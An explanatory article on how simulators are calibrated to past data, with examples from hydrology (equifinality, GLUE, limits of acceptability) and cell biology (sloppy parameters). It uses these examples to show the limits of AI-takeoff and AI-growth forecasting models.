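# Equifinality and sloppy parameters: what simulators that fit the past can say about AI growth

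## What does it mean to calibrate a simulator?

A simulator is a computer model that turns numbers describing a system into a simulated history and future of that system. Climate scientists run simulators of the atmosphere and oceans, hydrologists of river basins, and cardiologists of the heart. Almost every simulator contains quantities that nobody can measure directly. Calibrating a simulator means working out values for these quantities from whatever observations are available. The name for this task varies between fields, and *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (Wilkinson and Lanyon, 2023) lists model fitting, parameter estimation and model tuning as alternatives.

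A well-known difficulty in calibration is that very different settings of a simulator often match the observations about equally well but produce different predictions. Hydrologists call this equifinality. Biologists who model cells found a related pattern called sloppiness, in which a model's output depends strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on the rest.

Simulators of AI takeoff (the period in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors) and of AI-driven growth are tools for working out how trends in computing power, software and investment might play out together. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) produces dates for milestones such as the full automation of coding, and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) produces paths for automation and economic output. The events these simulators forecast have not happened yet, so their makers can fit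 them only to past trends.

### Structure, parameters and inputs

The structure of a simulator is its equations, which specify the quantities it tracks and how each affects the others. Inputs are conditions that people can control or measure in the real system. Parameters are numbers that affect the system's behaviour but that nobody can control or measure directly, such as the rate at which the deep ocean takes up heat. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, distinguish inputs from parameters in this way. They also distinguish physical parameters, which represent something in the world, from tuning parameters, which exist only to make the model work. A parameter set is a choice of one value for every parameter.

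A small AI simulator from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, shows how these parts fit together. Its structure, set out in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), is a pair of equations. One gives the rate at which software efficiency improves as a function of human labour, computing power and the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The other gives that share as a function of computing power and software efficiency. The model has eight parameters, one of which sets how quickly further software gains become harder to find. The modeller supplies the inputs, labour and computing power, year by year. For instance, labour doubles annually until 2029, while computing power grows 2.6-fold a year.

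### Two curves with the same past

Something much simpler is enough to show what can go wrong. Logistic growth is growth that starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling, which gives an S-shaped curve. People use it for epidemics, for the spread of new technologies and for populations that run short of food. Its structure is one equation for the speed at which a quantity y grows:

y′ = r · y · (1 − y/K)

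Here r is the growth rate and K is the ceiling. While y is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. As y approaches K the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. If y starts at 1, its value at time t is

y(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1) · e^(−rt))

Now fix the rate at 0.5 and compare a ceiling of 100 with a ceiling of 1,000.

| Time | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Gap |
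|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 5.7% |
| 5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 10% |
| 10 | 60 | 129 | 116% |
| 20 | 99.6 | 957 | 861% |

Suppose we take one reading at each of times 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a typical error of 10%. Even at time 4, where the curves are at about 6.9 and 7.3, the gap between them is smaller than the error in a single reading, so we cannot determine from these data which of the two ceilings is right. This hardly matters for a forecast of time 5, where the curves give 11 and 12, but by time 20 they give 99.6 and 957.

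This happens because the bracketed term has slowed growth only slightly by time 4, by about 7% with the ceiling of 100 and by less than 1% with the ceiling of 1,000. The readings therefore carry little information about either ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about S-shaped curves in general, that early data are informative about the growth rate but give very little information about the ceiling or about when growth will start to slow.

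The two ceilings are even harder to tell apart when the rate is also unknown, as it would be in practice. Raising the rate of the low-ceiling curve from 0.5 to 0.515 brings it within 1.5% of the high-ceiling curve at all four times. It still levels off at 100, so a 3% error in the rate has hidden a tenfold error in the ceiling.

All of this assumes that the growth is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues also consider a curve that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, then starts to slow. Nobody could infer that ceiling from readings taken below the halfway point, even with infinitely many perfect ones. Someone who fitted a logistic curve to those readings would still get a number for the ceiling, but it would come from the choice of equation, not the data.

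### Keeping one fit or keeping many

Calibration requires a measure of how far the simulated values lie from the observed ones. The usual score is found by dividing the difference at each reading by the typical size of the measurement error, squaring the result and adding up the squares, so a lower score means a better fit. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) explains that if the errors follow a normal distribution, the parameter set with the lowest score is also the one under which the data were most probable.

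Point calibration means finding the single best parameter set and forecasting from it. If the true ceiling is 100 and the errors are normal, the correct curve scores 4 on average, one point for each reading, and the wrong curve scores about 4.5. Chance moves both scores by far more than half a point, so the wrong curve gets the lower, and therefore better, score in about 37% of data sets. A forecaster who then uses the wrong curve predicts 957 for a quantity that will reach 99.6.

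When the ceiling is free to take any value, the best fit also tends to set it too low. The review *Forecasting* (2020) warns that fitting programs flatten an S-curve as early and as low as the procedure allows. Sandberg and colleagues also observe that early estimates of the ceiling drift towards twice the current level, and they suggest treating such an estimate as a lower bound unless there is reason to expect growth to slow sharply.

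The alternative is for the user to set an error tolerance in advance and keep every parameter set that scores below it. Wilkinson and Lanyon describe methods that do this. The parameter sets that are kept form the acceptable set.

Suppose the four readings fall exactly on the curve with the ceiling of 100. We hold the rate at 0.5 and accept any ceiling whose curve passes within 10% of every reading. Ceilings below about 35 fail because their curves are too low by time 4. Every higher ceiling passes, and so does exponential growth with no ceiling. The accepted curves range from 9.2 to 12.2 at time 5, and from 35 to about 22,000 at time 20.

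That range reflects what the four readings imply more accurately than either 99.6 or 957, but it is less useful than one would like, and it depends on a tolerance someone had to choose. Wilkinson and Lanyon mention rules of thumb based on three standard deviations for one family of methods. In another family, users often keep a fixed share of runs, such as the best 1%, because that is what their computing budget allows.

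Most simulators have too many parameters to map the acceptable set exactly, so modellers sample it. They draw parameter sets at random, run the simulator once with each (a Monte Carlo run), and discard those whose output misses the data by more than the tolerance. The remaining sets form an ensemble, and running the simulator forward with each one gives a spread of predictions.

The share of draws in each part of that spread depends on how the modeller made the draws, so it shouldn't simply be read as a probability. Ceilings between 35 and 10,000 all pass the test above. If every value in that range is equally likely, 90% of the draws exceed 1,000. If the draws are instead spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a ceiling between 100 and 200 comes up as often as one between 1,000 and 2,000, only 41% do. The modeller can't tell from the four readings which way of drawing is right.

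Some Monte Carlo forecasts also have no acceptable set. METR's note plots 40 runs with parameters drawn at random from ranges it describes as educated guesses. It does not then compare the runs with a longer record to rule any out. The note explains that AI automated very little AI research before 2025, so earlier data could hardly test a model of that automation.

### Fit, parameters and predictions

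Calibrating a simulator raises three separate questions: whether it fits the data, whether anyone knows its parameters, and whether its predictions are reliable. The answers can differ within a single case, but people often treat a good fit as evidence that the parameters are right, and right parameters as a guarantee of good forecasts.

Browning and Simpson (2023), in *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, used a four-parameter model to generate artificial data on the growth of small balls of tumour cells. They then fitted several other models to the data, ranging from the two-parameter logistic curve to an eight-parameter model of nutrients and cell death. The fitted curves were indistinguishable by eye. When they fitted the logistic curve to a noise-free version of the data, it gave a growth rate of 1.21 a day, against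 a true value of 1, and a final radius of 316 micrometres, against a true value of 320. So the logistic curve fitted the data very well and gave a nearly perfect long-run prediction, even though its growth rate was too high by about a fifth.

The prediction worked because the data covered 21 days, long enough for growth to level off. When Browning and Simpson used only the first five days of data, they could no longer estimate the final radius, only establish that it must exceed the sizes already observed.

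A good fit, then, is weak evidence about anything outside the data. A flexible simulator can even match the noise in its observations, which makes it worse at predicting new ones. Modellers guard against this by fitting the simulator to part of the data and checking the result against the rest. This check catches some failures, but it cannot test a forecast of conditions that none of the data cover. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used a bell-shaped curve of oil extraction to predict that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many similar forecasts followed, and production was still rising when Sandberg and colleagues reviewed them in 2021.

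A parameter is identifiable if data can determine its value. It is structurally identifiable if unlimited, perfect data would determine it, and practically identifiable if the data people actually have are enough. The logistic ceiling is structurally identifiable, because three exact readings determine it, but four early readings with 10% errors barely constrain it.

A precisely estimated parameter may still differ from the physical quantity it is named after. Wilkinson and Lanyon give the example of viscosity in global climate models. Because these models divide the ocean into coarse blocks, they need a viscosity much larger than that of real seawater to behave realistically. Such differences come from model discrepancy, the gap that remains between simulator and reality because their structures differ. Modellers can add a correction term for the gap and estimate it along with the parameters,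 but the effects of the two are hard to tell apart. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) concludes that prior knowledge has to constrain at least one of them.

A prediction can be accurate even when some parameters are poorly known. The forecast for time 5 was good to within a few units, although the ceiling could have been anything above 35. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) state in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* that the prediction must depend on the same combinations of parameters that the data constrain. The forecast for time 20 does not meet this condition because it depends almost entirely on the ceiling.

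Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spain's count of active COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. The model matched the past well, but its 95% range for the following weeks stretched from an epidemic that levelled off to one that kept growing exponentially. The lockdown brought the epidemic under control in only 26% of simulated outcomes. Cases peaked around 18 April, but this isn't evidence that 26% was too low, because the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March and so changed the conditions the forecast assumed.

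Better data would not have made the forecast reliable. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with complete, noise-free data generated by their own model, so the model's structure was certain to be correct. When they fitted it to only the growth phase of the epidemic, the futures compatible with the data still varied widely. The lockdown worked in 3% of them, even though it could not work under the parameter values that had generated the data.

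## What did hydrologists find when they calibrated catchment models?

A catchment is the area of land that drains to a single point on a river. Hydrologists simulate one with a rainfall-runoff model, which calculates the river's flow, usually day by day, mainly from a record of rainfall. Its equations describe how water moves through a few stores, such as vegetation, soil and groundwater, at rates that depend on the parameters.

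*Equifinality and Flux Mapping* (Khatami, Peel and colleagues, 2019) applied a model called SIMHYD to rivers across Australia. SIMHYD has seven parameters. One is the amount of rain that vegetation can hold before any reaches the ground, and another sets how fast groundwater drains into the river. Water in the model can reach the river in three ways. It runs off the surface when rain falls faster than the soil can absorb it, flows through or over soil that is already wet, or seeps out slowly as groundwater, which hydrologists call baseflow.

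In a 1975 PhD thesis, Keith Beven, a hydrologist at Lancaster University, tried something close to replacing fitting with soil measurements, using a detailed model of the East Twin, a 21-hectare catchment in Britain. Beven (2001) recalls in *How far can we go in distributed hydrological modelling?* that the model failed to reproduce the river flow, the water table level or the uneven way water entered the stream. Beven never published the results.

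Modellers had to fit parameters partly because computers of the time could handle only a coarse grid, but a finer grid would have needed fitting too. Soil varies from one metre to the next, and nobody can measure the ground below a whole hillside. Averaging a few samples is not enough, because the equations for flow are nonlinear and the wettest or leakiest spots may control how the catchment responds. Modellers therefore calibrate their models against the river's observed flow.

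### Where the idea came from

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy used the word equifinality in *General System Theory* (1968) for systems that can reach the same end state by different routes. Geomorphologists, who study landforms, used it because quite different processes and histories can produce similar landforms, so the landform alone may not reveal how it arose. According to Khatami and colleagues, Beven brought the word into hydrological modelling in his 1975 thesis.

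The method of testing large numbers of random parameter sets began outside hydrology. In *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, Beven (2005) traces its use in geophysics to Frank Press's 1968 study of the Earth's interior. Press generated five million random models of how density and wave speeds vary with depth, then checked them against the Earth's mass, its moment of inertia, the travel times of earthquake waves and 97 periods at which the planet vibrates. Six of the random models passed every test, but the standard model of the day did not. Press discarded three of the six as physically implausible.

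George Hornberger, Robert Spear and Peter Young developed a similar procedure for water quality around 1980. They ran a simulator with many random parameter sets and sorted the runs into those that behaved like the real system, which they called behavioural, and those that did not. Comparing the parameter values in the two groups showed which parameters mattered. The cutoff was often arbitrary, because fits ranged gradually from good to bad. In a 1985 study, Hornberger and colleagues classed the best 30% of runs as behavioural.

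Beven began running Monte Carlo experiments on hydrological models at the University of Virginia in 1980 (Beven 2014, *Testing models as hypotheses*). He found good fits throughout the parameter ranges. A group at the University of Arizona reported the same pattern in 1992 and concluded that hydrologists needed better algorithms for finding the best parameter set. Beven and Andrew Binley, at Lancaster, concluded that no search would settle which set was best, and that same year they published a method for forecasting with many sets together.

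Beven states the argument most fully in his manifesto. According to the equifinality thesis, many different representations of a catchment are acceptable, modellers cannot easily reject them using the available data, and forecasters should take all of them into account when estimating uncertainty. The first two claims are findings that further modelling could contradict, while the third is a recommendation and has been more contentious.

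### How many parameter sets fit?

MAGIC is a model of how acid rain changes the chemistry of soils and streams. Page, Beven and colleagues (2003), in *Investigating the uncertainty in predicting responses to atmospheric deposition*, applied it to the Afon Gwy, a Welsh catchment of just under four square kilometres, for the years 1851 to 2041. They varied 12 parameters over nine million runs and accepted 5,700, or about one in 1,600. Even with so few runs accepted, the accepted parameter values were spread widely across the ranges of most of the parameters.

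This is partly due to the catchment. Its rocks weather slowly, and Page and colleagues found that the assumed starting conditions and the assumed history of acid deposition controlled the output more than the model's own dynamics did. Parameters with little influence on the output can take almost any value without much effect on the fit.

Khatami and colleagues show how much the share of parameter sets that fit nearly as well as the best one can vary between catchments, even with the same model. They drew a million parameter sets for SIMHYD in each of 53 catchments and scored the runs by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a standard measure in hydrology. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the model's total squared error to that from always predicting the average flow. A perfect fit scores 1, and a model that predicts no better than the average scores 0. They then counted the runs that scored within a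 given percentage of the best score a separate search algorithm found. The table gives the shares for the five catchments they describe in detail.

| Catchment | Best score | Share within 5% of best | Share within 15% of best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dombakup Brook | 0.75 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| Albert River | 0.75 | 0.06% | 0.8% |
| Kandanga Creek | 0.75 | 0.13% | 6.5% |
| Bremer River | 0.78 | 0.36% | 4.8% |
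| Carmila Creek | 0.81 | 6.9% | 50% |

Carmila Creek has the best fit of the five catchments and also by far the most parameter sets that fit almost as well, so a good fit doesn't show that the data have narrowed down the parameters. The share of parameter sets that come close always depends on how the modellers drew them. Here it also depends on a tolerance defined relative to the best run rather than by the accuracy of the river measurements.

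Calibration sometimes finds no acceptable parameter set. TOPMODEL is a rainfall-runoff model that uses the shape of the land to work out where soil becomes saturated. Freer and Beven (2001), in *Equifinality, data assimilation, and uncertainty estimation in mechanistic modelling*, used it on the Maimai catchment in New Zealand to illustrate forecasting with an ensemble of acceptable parameter sets. In another application of TOPMODEL, Freer and colleagues (2002) found that no parameter set met their standard.

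### Reading a dotty plot

Hydrologists usually display such results in dotty plots, one for each parameter, so a model with 12 parameters needs 12 plots. Each plot shows every run as one dot. The dot's horizontal position is the parameter's value in that run, and its height is the run's score, with better fits higher up.

If the upper edge of the cloud rises to a peak, good fits occur only near one value, so the data constrain that parameter. If the edge is flat, good fits occur across the whole range. Many poor runs normally lie below a flat edge, often at exactly the same parameter value as good ones. Beven concluded in his 2001 lecture that the quality of a fit depends on the whole parameter set, and very rarely on one value in it. A modeller who combines individually sensible values from different published studies may therefore end up with a set that fits badly.

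The data can carry information about a parameter even when its dotty plot has a flat top. If the flow depends only on the product of two parameters, doubling one and halving the other leaves the fit unchanged. Both plots then have flat tops, even if the data determine the product precisely. Each dotty plot shows the fit against only one parameter, so it hides relationships between parameters.

### Parameters, structures and internal flows

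Most hydrologists who write about equifinality mean equifinality of parameters, where different values in the same equations give similar output. In equifinality of structures, different equations give similar output. This is harder to explore because someone has to build each alternative, and modellers tend to stay with what they know. Khatami and colleagues cite a survey by Nans Addor and Lieke Melsen, which found that the institution of a paper's first author was a clear predictor of which model the paper used.

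Changing a model's parameters can also change its structure. For example, setting the capacity of SIMHYD's vegetation store to zero removes the store from the model.

Equifinality of internal flows means that two runs can produce the same river flow from different mixtures of surface runoff, soil water and groundwater. Khatami and colleagues plotted every acceptable run on a triangle whose corners represent these three routes. A run with only groundwater sits at one corner, and an even mixture sits in the middle. At Dombakup Brook, the runs clustered near the groundwater corner, and even among those scoring within 5% of the best, no more than about 20% of the water came by another route. At Carmila Creek, the 287 runs within 1% of the best covered about a quarter of the triangle, and the runs within 5% filled nearly all of it.

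The flow record at Carmila Creek does not settle whether the river is fed mainly from the surface or from below ground. This may not matter for predicting next month's flow under ordinary weather, but it does matter for predicting the effect of paving over part of the catchment, because paving changes how much water runs off the surface and how much soaks in. The usual dotty plots and parameter distributions for these catchments gave little indication of how differently the water was moving.

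### Why the data do not single out one parameter set

One cause is that rainfall-runoff models have many parameters, and the flow record at a single outlet contains limited information. Modellers add processes to make the models more realistic, and each process needs parameters, but often nobody collects new data to estimate them.

Modellers have to estimate the rain over a whole catchment from a few gauges, and errors in those estimates can also make a wrong parameter value look right. Beven's manifesto describes what can happen when modellers let the calibration correct the rainfall. Models often underpredict flow when a catchment is wetting up after a long dry spell. Raising the recorded rain for those storms improves the fit, but it may leave too much water in the simulated soil, which the calibration can offset by lowering the rain in later storms. The fit improves with each adjustment,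 but the corrected rainfall may only loosely match the rain that fell.

Errors in the model's structure have much the same effect, because parameters shift to compensate for them, as viscosity does in global climate models. The size of the shift depends on the weather during the calibration period, and hydrologists generally find that the best parameter set changes when they calibrate to different years.

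The quantities that models calculate also differ from those that instruments measure, even when they share a name. A model's soil moisture may be an average over a block several metres wide, while a soil sample gives the moisture at a point and other instruments average over tens of centimetres. Some of the difference between simulated and observed values therefore comes from this difference in scale rather than from an error in either.

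At any one place and time, the modeller sees a single number, the gap between simulation and observation, and all of these causes may have contributed to it. To separate them, the modeller has to make assumptions about how large each one is and how it behaves, and those assumptions are hard to check against the data.

Beven (2002) argues in *Towards a coherent philosophy for modelling the environment* that longer records and additional kinds of data can reduce equifinality but not remove it, and that greater physical realism can make it worse by adding parameters. Even perfect equations would need values for the soil and rock of a particular place, and nobody could measure all of those.

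The evidence on whether additional data reduces equifinality is mixed. The manifesto reports that measurements from many points within a catchment had done disappointingly little, but additional measurements made a great difference in a study by Brian Ebel and Keith Loague. They simulated an experimental catchment under five different sets of starting and boundary conditions, and all five runs reproduced the river flow reasonably well, with scores from 0.66 to 0.82. But four of the five matched water pressure measured underground at three locations less well than a constant average would have. The exception had scored 0.76 on flow, below the best score of 0.82.

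### Forecasting with many parameter sets

In 1992, Beven and Binley published a method called Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE), which is simple enough to carry out by hand on a very small model.

Suppose 100 millimetres of rain falls in one storm. A share c of it enters an underground store, and each day a share k of whatever is in the store drains into the river. The flow on day t, expressed as a depth of water over the catchment, is

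flow = 100 · c · k · (1 − k)^(t−1)

The observed flows on the first three days are 10, 8 and 7 millimetres, and we want to predict the flow on day 10.

The modeller starts with Monte Carlo runs, drawing each parameter from a plausible range. We use six runs here, though real applications use thousands or millions. The modeller scores each run by its mean squared error over the three days, rejects those that score above a chosen cutoff, which we set at 1, and weights the rest by how well they fit. A common choice of weight is 1 divided by the mean squared error, rescaled so that the weights add up to 100%.

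| Run | c | k | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Mean squared error | Weight | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.35 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 2.7 | rejected | – |
| B | 0.4 | 0.25 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 0.71 | 9% | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.20 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 0.12 | 55% | 1.3 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.12 | 9.6 | 8.4 | 7.4 | 0.18 | 36% | 3.0 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.30 | 27.0 | 18.9 | 13.2 | 149 | rejected | – |
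| F | 0.6 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 31 | rejected | – |

To make the forecast, the modeller sorts the surviving predictions from lowest to highest and adds up their weights. The running total passes 50% at run C, so the central forecast for day 10 is 1.3 millimetres. Most published studies report the range from the 5% point to the 95% point of this total, which here is 0.8 to 3.0 millimetres. Point calibration would have kept only run C and given 1.3 with no range, even though run D fits almost as well and predicts more than twice as much water.

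The product of c and k is similar in all three surviving parameter sets, between 0.096 and 0.10, because it sets the flow on day 1. The sets differ in how much water is in the store and how fast it drains, and the forecast for day 10 depends heavily on the drainage rate.

The weights also depend on a power that the modeller chooses, since the data do not determine it. The modeller raises 1 divided by the mean squared error to this power before rescaling. A power of 0 would give each of the three remaining runs a third of the weight, while a power of 10 would give run C nearly 99%.

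### Limits of acceptability

In this basic form of GLUE, a run can pass because its average score is good, even if it is badly wrong at an important moment. Beven's manifesto proposed a stricter test, in which the modeller sets upper and lower limits around every observation before running the model. The limits should allow for errors in the measured flow, the effect of errors in the rainfall, and any mismatch between the measured and simulated quantities. A parameter set is acceptable only if its output stays within the limits at every observation, and its weight then depends on how close the output is to the observed values.

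With limits set 10% above and below each of the three observations, run B fails because its value of 5.6 on day 3 is below the lower limit of 6.3. Runs C and D pass. With limits of 5%, all six runs fail.

The same has happened in real studies. The manifesto mentions a catchment model for which every parameter set failed 10 of 13 tests, and a model of algae in a Dutch lake whose makers had to widen their limits by half before any run passed. Page, Whyatt and colleagues (2004), in *Uncertainty in Modelled Estimates of Acid Deposition Across Wales*, found no run of an acid rain model that matched the observations at all 25 of their sites. They relaxed the requirement so that they would have runs to predict with, and kept 2,101.

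Beven considers a complete failure useful because it shows that something is wrong with the model or the data, and hydrologists learn less from models that work. But it leaves anyone who needed a forecast without one. In that case, the manifesto allows modellers to widen the limits if they say so and give their reasons. This is a reasonable compromise, although limits widened until some runs pass are a weak test.

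### Are the weights probabilities?

GLUE spread quickly, partly because it requires no changes to the simulator and little statistical training. Statisticians and some hydrologists objected that the "likelihood" in its name was not a true likelihood. In formal Bayesian inference, a likelihood is the probability of the observed data given a parameter set, and it follows from an explicit description of the errors. Pietro Mantovan and Ezio Todini argued in 2006 that GLUE, with weights chosen by the modeller, was incoherent, meaning that it broke the rules of probability. Martina and Mantovan (2007) argued that it cannot extract information from observations efficiently, and Jery Stedinger and colleagues criticised its informal likelihoods in 2008.

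If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a constant but unknown size, the formal weight of a parameter set is roughly 1 divided by the mean squared error, raised to the power n/2, where n is the number of observations. Take two parameter sets whose mean squared errors differ by 10%. With a power of 1, as in the example above, GLUE favours the better one by 1.1 to 1, however long the record is. With a year of daily readings, the formal method favours it by about 36 million to 1. Vrugt, ter Braak and colleagues (2008), in *Equifinality of formal (DREAM) and informal (GLUE) Bayesian approaches in hydrologic modeling?*, also criticise the usual GLUE weight for treating a handful of measurements as no less informative than a long record.

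Informal weights can also change with the way the modeller divides up the same data. Suppose one parameter set has a mean squared error of 1 in the first year and 3 in the second, while another has 2 in both. Over the two years their errors are equal, and so are their weights. If the modeller instead computes a weight for each year, as the inverse of that year's error, and multiplies the two as one would with probabilities, the first set gets 1/3 and the second 1/4.

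Beven, Smith and Freer (2008) replied in *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?* that formal Bayesian inference is a special case of GLUE. GLUE is coherent when the modeller uses the formal likelihood as the weight, but they objected to the very strong assumptions about the errors that this requires. A ratio of 36 million to 1 is justified if the model is correct and its daily errors are independent random noise. But if the rainfall record is wrong for weeks at a time, or the model misrepresents how soil dries out, another year's weather could easily reverse a difference of 10%.

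Some data may even be misleading. In a 2014 talk, Beven recommended checking whether more water left the catchment after a storm than the gauges recorded as rain. No correct model could reproduce such an event, and a method that treats every reading as reliable will distort the parameters to fit it.

Those on the formal side respond by describing the errors better. Vrugt and colleagues let each day's error depend on the previous day's and give every storm its own rainfall correction factor, which they estimate together with the other parameters. Beven worries, as described earlier, that such corrections can absorb faults in the model itself.

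Each side seems right about the other's weak point. GLUE's weights are not probabilities in the ordinary sense, and Beven's manifesto states that GLUE's prediction ranges are not guaranteed to contain a given percentage of future observations. A formal 95% range is meant to contain 95% of them, but how reliably it does so depends on how well the errors are described.

Vrugt and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by applying both methods to HYMOD, a simple catchment model. The two methods produced very similar ranges for total river flow. Vrugt and colleagues concluded that the approaches had more in common than the debate suggested, and that the main advantage of the formal one was its attempt to separate the contributions of rainfall, parameters and model structure to the uncertainty. The methods won't always agree this closely, because the width of a GLUE range depends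 on the cutoff and weights that the modeller chooses.

### Where the dispute stands

The two camps have since moved closer on methods. Sadegh and Vrugt (2013), in *Bridging the gap between GLUE and formal statistical approaches*, connected GLUE with approximate Bayesian computation, a family of techniques that compare simulated with observed data without needing a formula for the likelihood. Jasper Vrugt and Beven, who had been on different sides of the argument, then wrote *Embracing Equifinality with Efficiency* (2017), which adapted DREAM, a search algorithm from the formal side, to look for parameter sets that satisfy limits of acceptability.

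GLUE users have mostly drawn parameter sets uniformly across the allowed ranges. When the acceptable sets occupy a tiny part of that space, even millions of draws may miss them, and the modeller may reject a model that has acceptable sets. DREAM concentrates its runs where the fits are good, so it finds sets that uniform sampling misses. In some of the reported cases where every run failed, the search could therefore have missed acceptable parameter sets.

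Vrugt and Beven state that their paper is about how to apply GLUE efficiently, not whether it is a valid choice, and they do not claim to agree on that original question. They also acknowledge that there is no commonly accepted way to decide how far errors in the rainfall should widen the limits, except in artificial cases where the modeller created the errors. In all other cases the modeller must use judgement, as when choosing an error model in the formal approach.

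The disagreement was always narrower for flood forecasting, where forecasters receive new river readings during a flood and can correct their model each time. In his manifesto, Beven accepts that formal statistical methods suit this work, because the aim is an accurate forecast for the next few hours and it matters little whether the parameters are realistic. His case for equifinality is about simulation, in which the modeller has to predict what a catchment will do without new readings to correct the model.

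## What did systems biologists find when they fitted models of cells?

Systems biologists build simulators of the chemical reactions inside cells. Each reaction has a rate, which is usually very hard to measure in a living cell and may be quite different in a test tube. Modellers therefore fit the rates to experiments on whole cells, much as hydrologists fit their parameters to river flow. Biologists can test the fitted model more easily, because they can block one reaction in a dish of cells and see what happens, while hydrologists can rarely pave over half a catchment to check a forecast.

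### The PC12 model

PC12 cells come from a tumour of the rat adrenal gland. They divide when they receive a protein called epidermal growth factor (EGF), and come to resemble nerve cells after prolonged treatment with another protein, nerve growth factor (NGF). Both signals pass through a protein called Ras and activate a protein called ERK. EGF activates ERK briefly, while NGF keeps it active, and this difference seems to determine how the cell responds.

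In *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks*, Brown, Hill and colleagues (2004) described this network with 28 differential equations and 48 rate parameters. They fitted the model to 68 data points from 14 time series recorded in seven experiments. Because the experiments used different units, the fit also had to set 11 scale factors, making 59 unknowns for 68 data points.

They sampled parameter sets rather than relying on the best fit, using a random walk that visits better-fitting sets more often. The walk produced over 15,000 sets, and they kept 704 that were far enough apart in the walk to count as independent.

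The fit left every parameter very uncertain. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) reports that the 95% interval for each of the 48 parameters spanned more than a factor of 50. Brown and colleagues' original error bars, which are based on a cruder approximation, all exceed a factor of 1,000.

The model's predictions were much less uncertain. One branch of the network runs through an enzyme called PI3K and dampens the signal to ERK. Brown and colleagues expected this branch to explain why ERK responds only briefly to EGF. If it did, blocking PI3K would make the response last and might turn the cells into nerve cells. The ensemble instead predicted that the response would stay brief. When Brown and colleagues treated cells with a PI3K inhibitor, ERK activity did stay brief after EGF, and the cells did not change shape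 significantly.

This was a success, because the prediction contradicted what the modellers expected and concerned an experiment whose result they did not have. But the check was only qualitative, because they read ERK activity from bands on a gel, which show whether a signal lasts but are a weak test of a precise numerical range. The PI3K branch also mattered little in the model. Removing it raised the error of the best fit by only about 30% and left the predictions much the same.

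The ensemble also showed which predictions were uncertain. It predicted that blocking Rap1, a protein on another branch, would make ERK's response to NGF brief. This matched published experiments, but the prediction was clear only within one standard deviation of the ensemble's average and was ambiguous at two.

### Stiff and sloppy directions

A prediction can be precise even when every parameter is uncertain, because the parameters can compensate for each other, as in the catchment models. When two proteins bind and separate, for example, the rest of the network may respond only to the ratio of the binding rate to the separation rate. Finding such combinations in a model with 48 parameters requires some mathematics.

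The starting point is the cost, which is half the sum of squared errors used to score fits earlier:

C = ½ Σ r², where r = (simulated value − reference value) / measurement error

The reference values can be real data, or the model's own output at some chosen parameter set. At the parameter set with the lowest cost, the slope of the cost is zero in every direction, so what matters for a small step is how sharply the cost curves upwards. The Hessian is the matrix of these curvatures:

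H_ij = ∂²C / (∂ log θ_i ∂ log θ_j)

Here θ_i is the i-th parameter. The logarithms make each step a relative change, which suits parameters with different units and very different sizes.

The Fisher information matrix comes from the sensitivity of each reading to each parameter:

F_ij = Σ (∂r/∂ log θ_i) · (∂r/∂ log θ_j), summed over the readings

The diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix measure how strongly the readings respond to each parameter. The other entries measure how similarly two parameters affect the readings. When the reference values are the model's own output, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian at the parameter values that produced that output. With real data, it approximates the Hessian and is convenient because it needs only first derivatives.

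The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions in the space of log parameters, and each has an eigenvalue λ. A small step of length s along an eigenvector raises the cost by ½λs². The parameter sets below a given cost therefore form an ellipsoid whose width along each eigenvector is proportional to 1/√λ. If one eigenvalue is a million times smaller than another, the ellipsoid is a thousand times wider in that direction. Directions with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small eigenvalues are called sloppy. If an eigenvalue is zero, a small step in that direction does not change the readings, to a first approximation.

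The storm example from the GLUE calculation, where c is the share of rain that enters the store and k the share that drains each day, is small enough to work through. With an error of 1 millimetre in each reading, the Fisher matrix at run C (c = 0.5, k = 0.2) is

| | log c | log k |
|---|---|---|
| log c | 205 | 168 |
| log k | 168 | 146 |

The eigenvalues are about 347 for the stiff direction and 4.6 for the sloppy one. Moving in the stiff direction raises c and k together, which changes their product and therefore the flow on day 1. Moving in the sloppy direction raises one and lowers the other. In this approximation, raising c by 4% and k by 3.5% worsens the fit about as much as raising c by 35% and lowering k by 30%.

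The labels "stiff" and "sloppy" apply only to the readings used to fit the model. The flow on day 10 was not one of those readings, and the stiff step leaves its forecast at 1.3 millimetres, while the sloppy step raises it to 2.4. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues give the same warning in *Think before you fit* (2025) about any use of a model outside the conditions its data came from.

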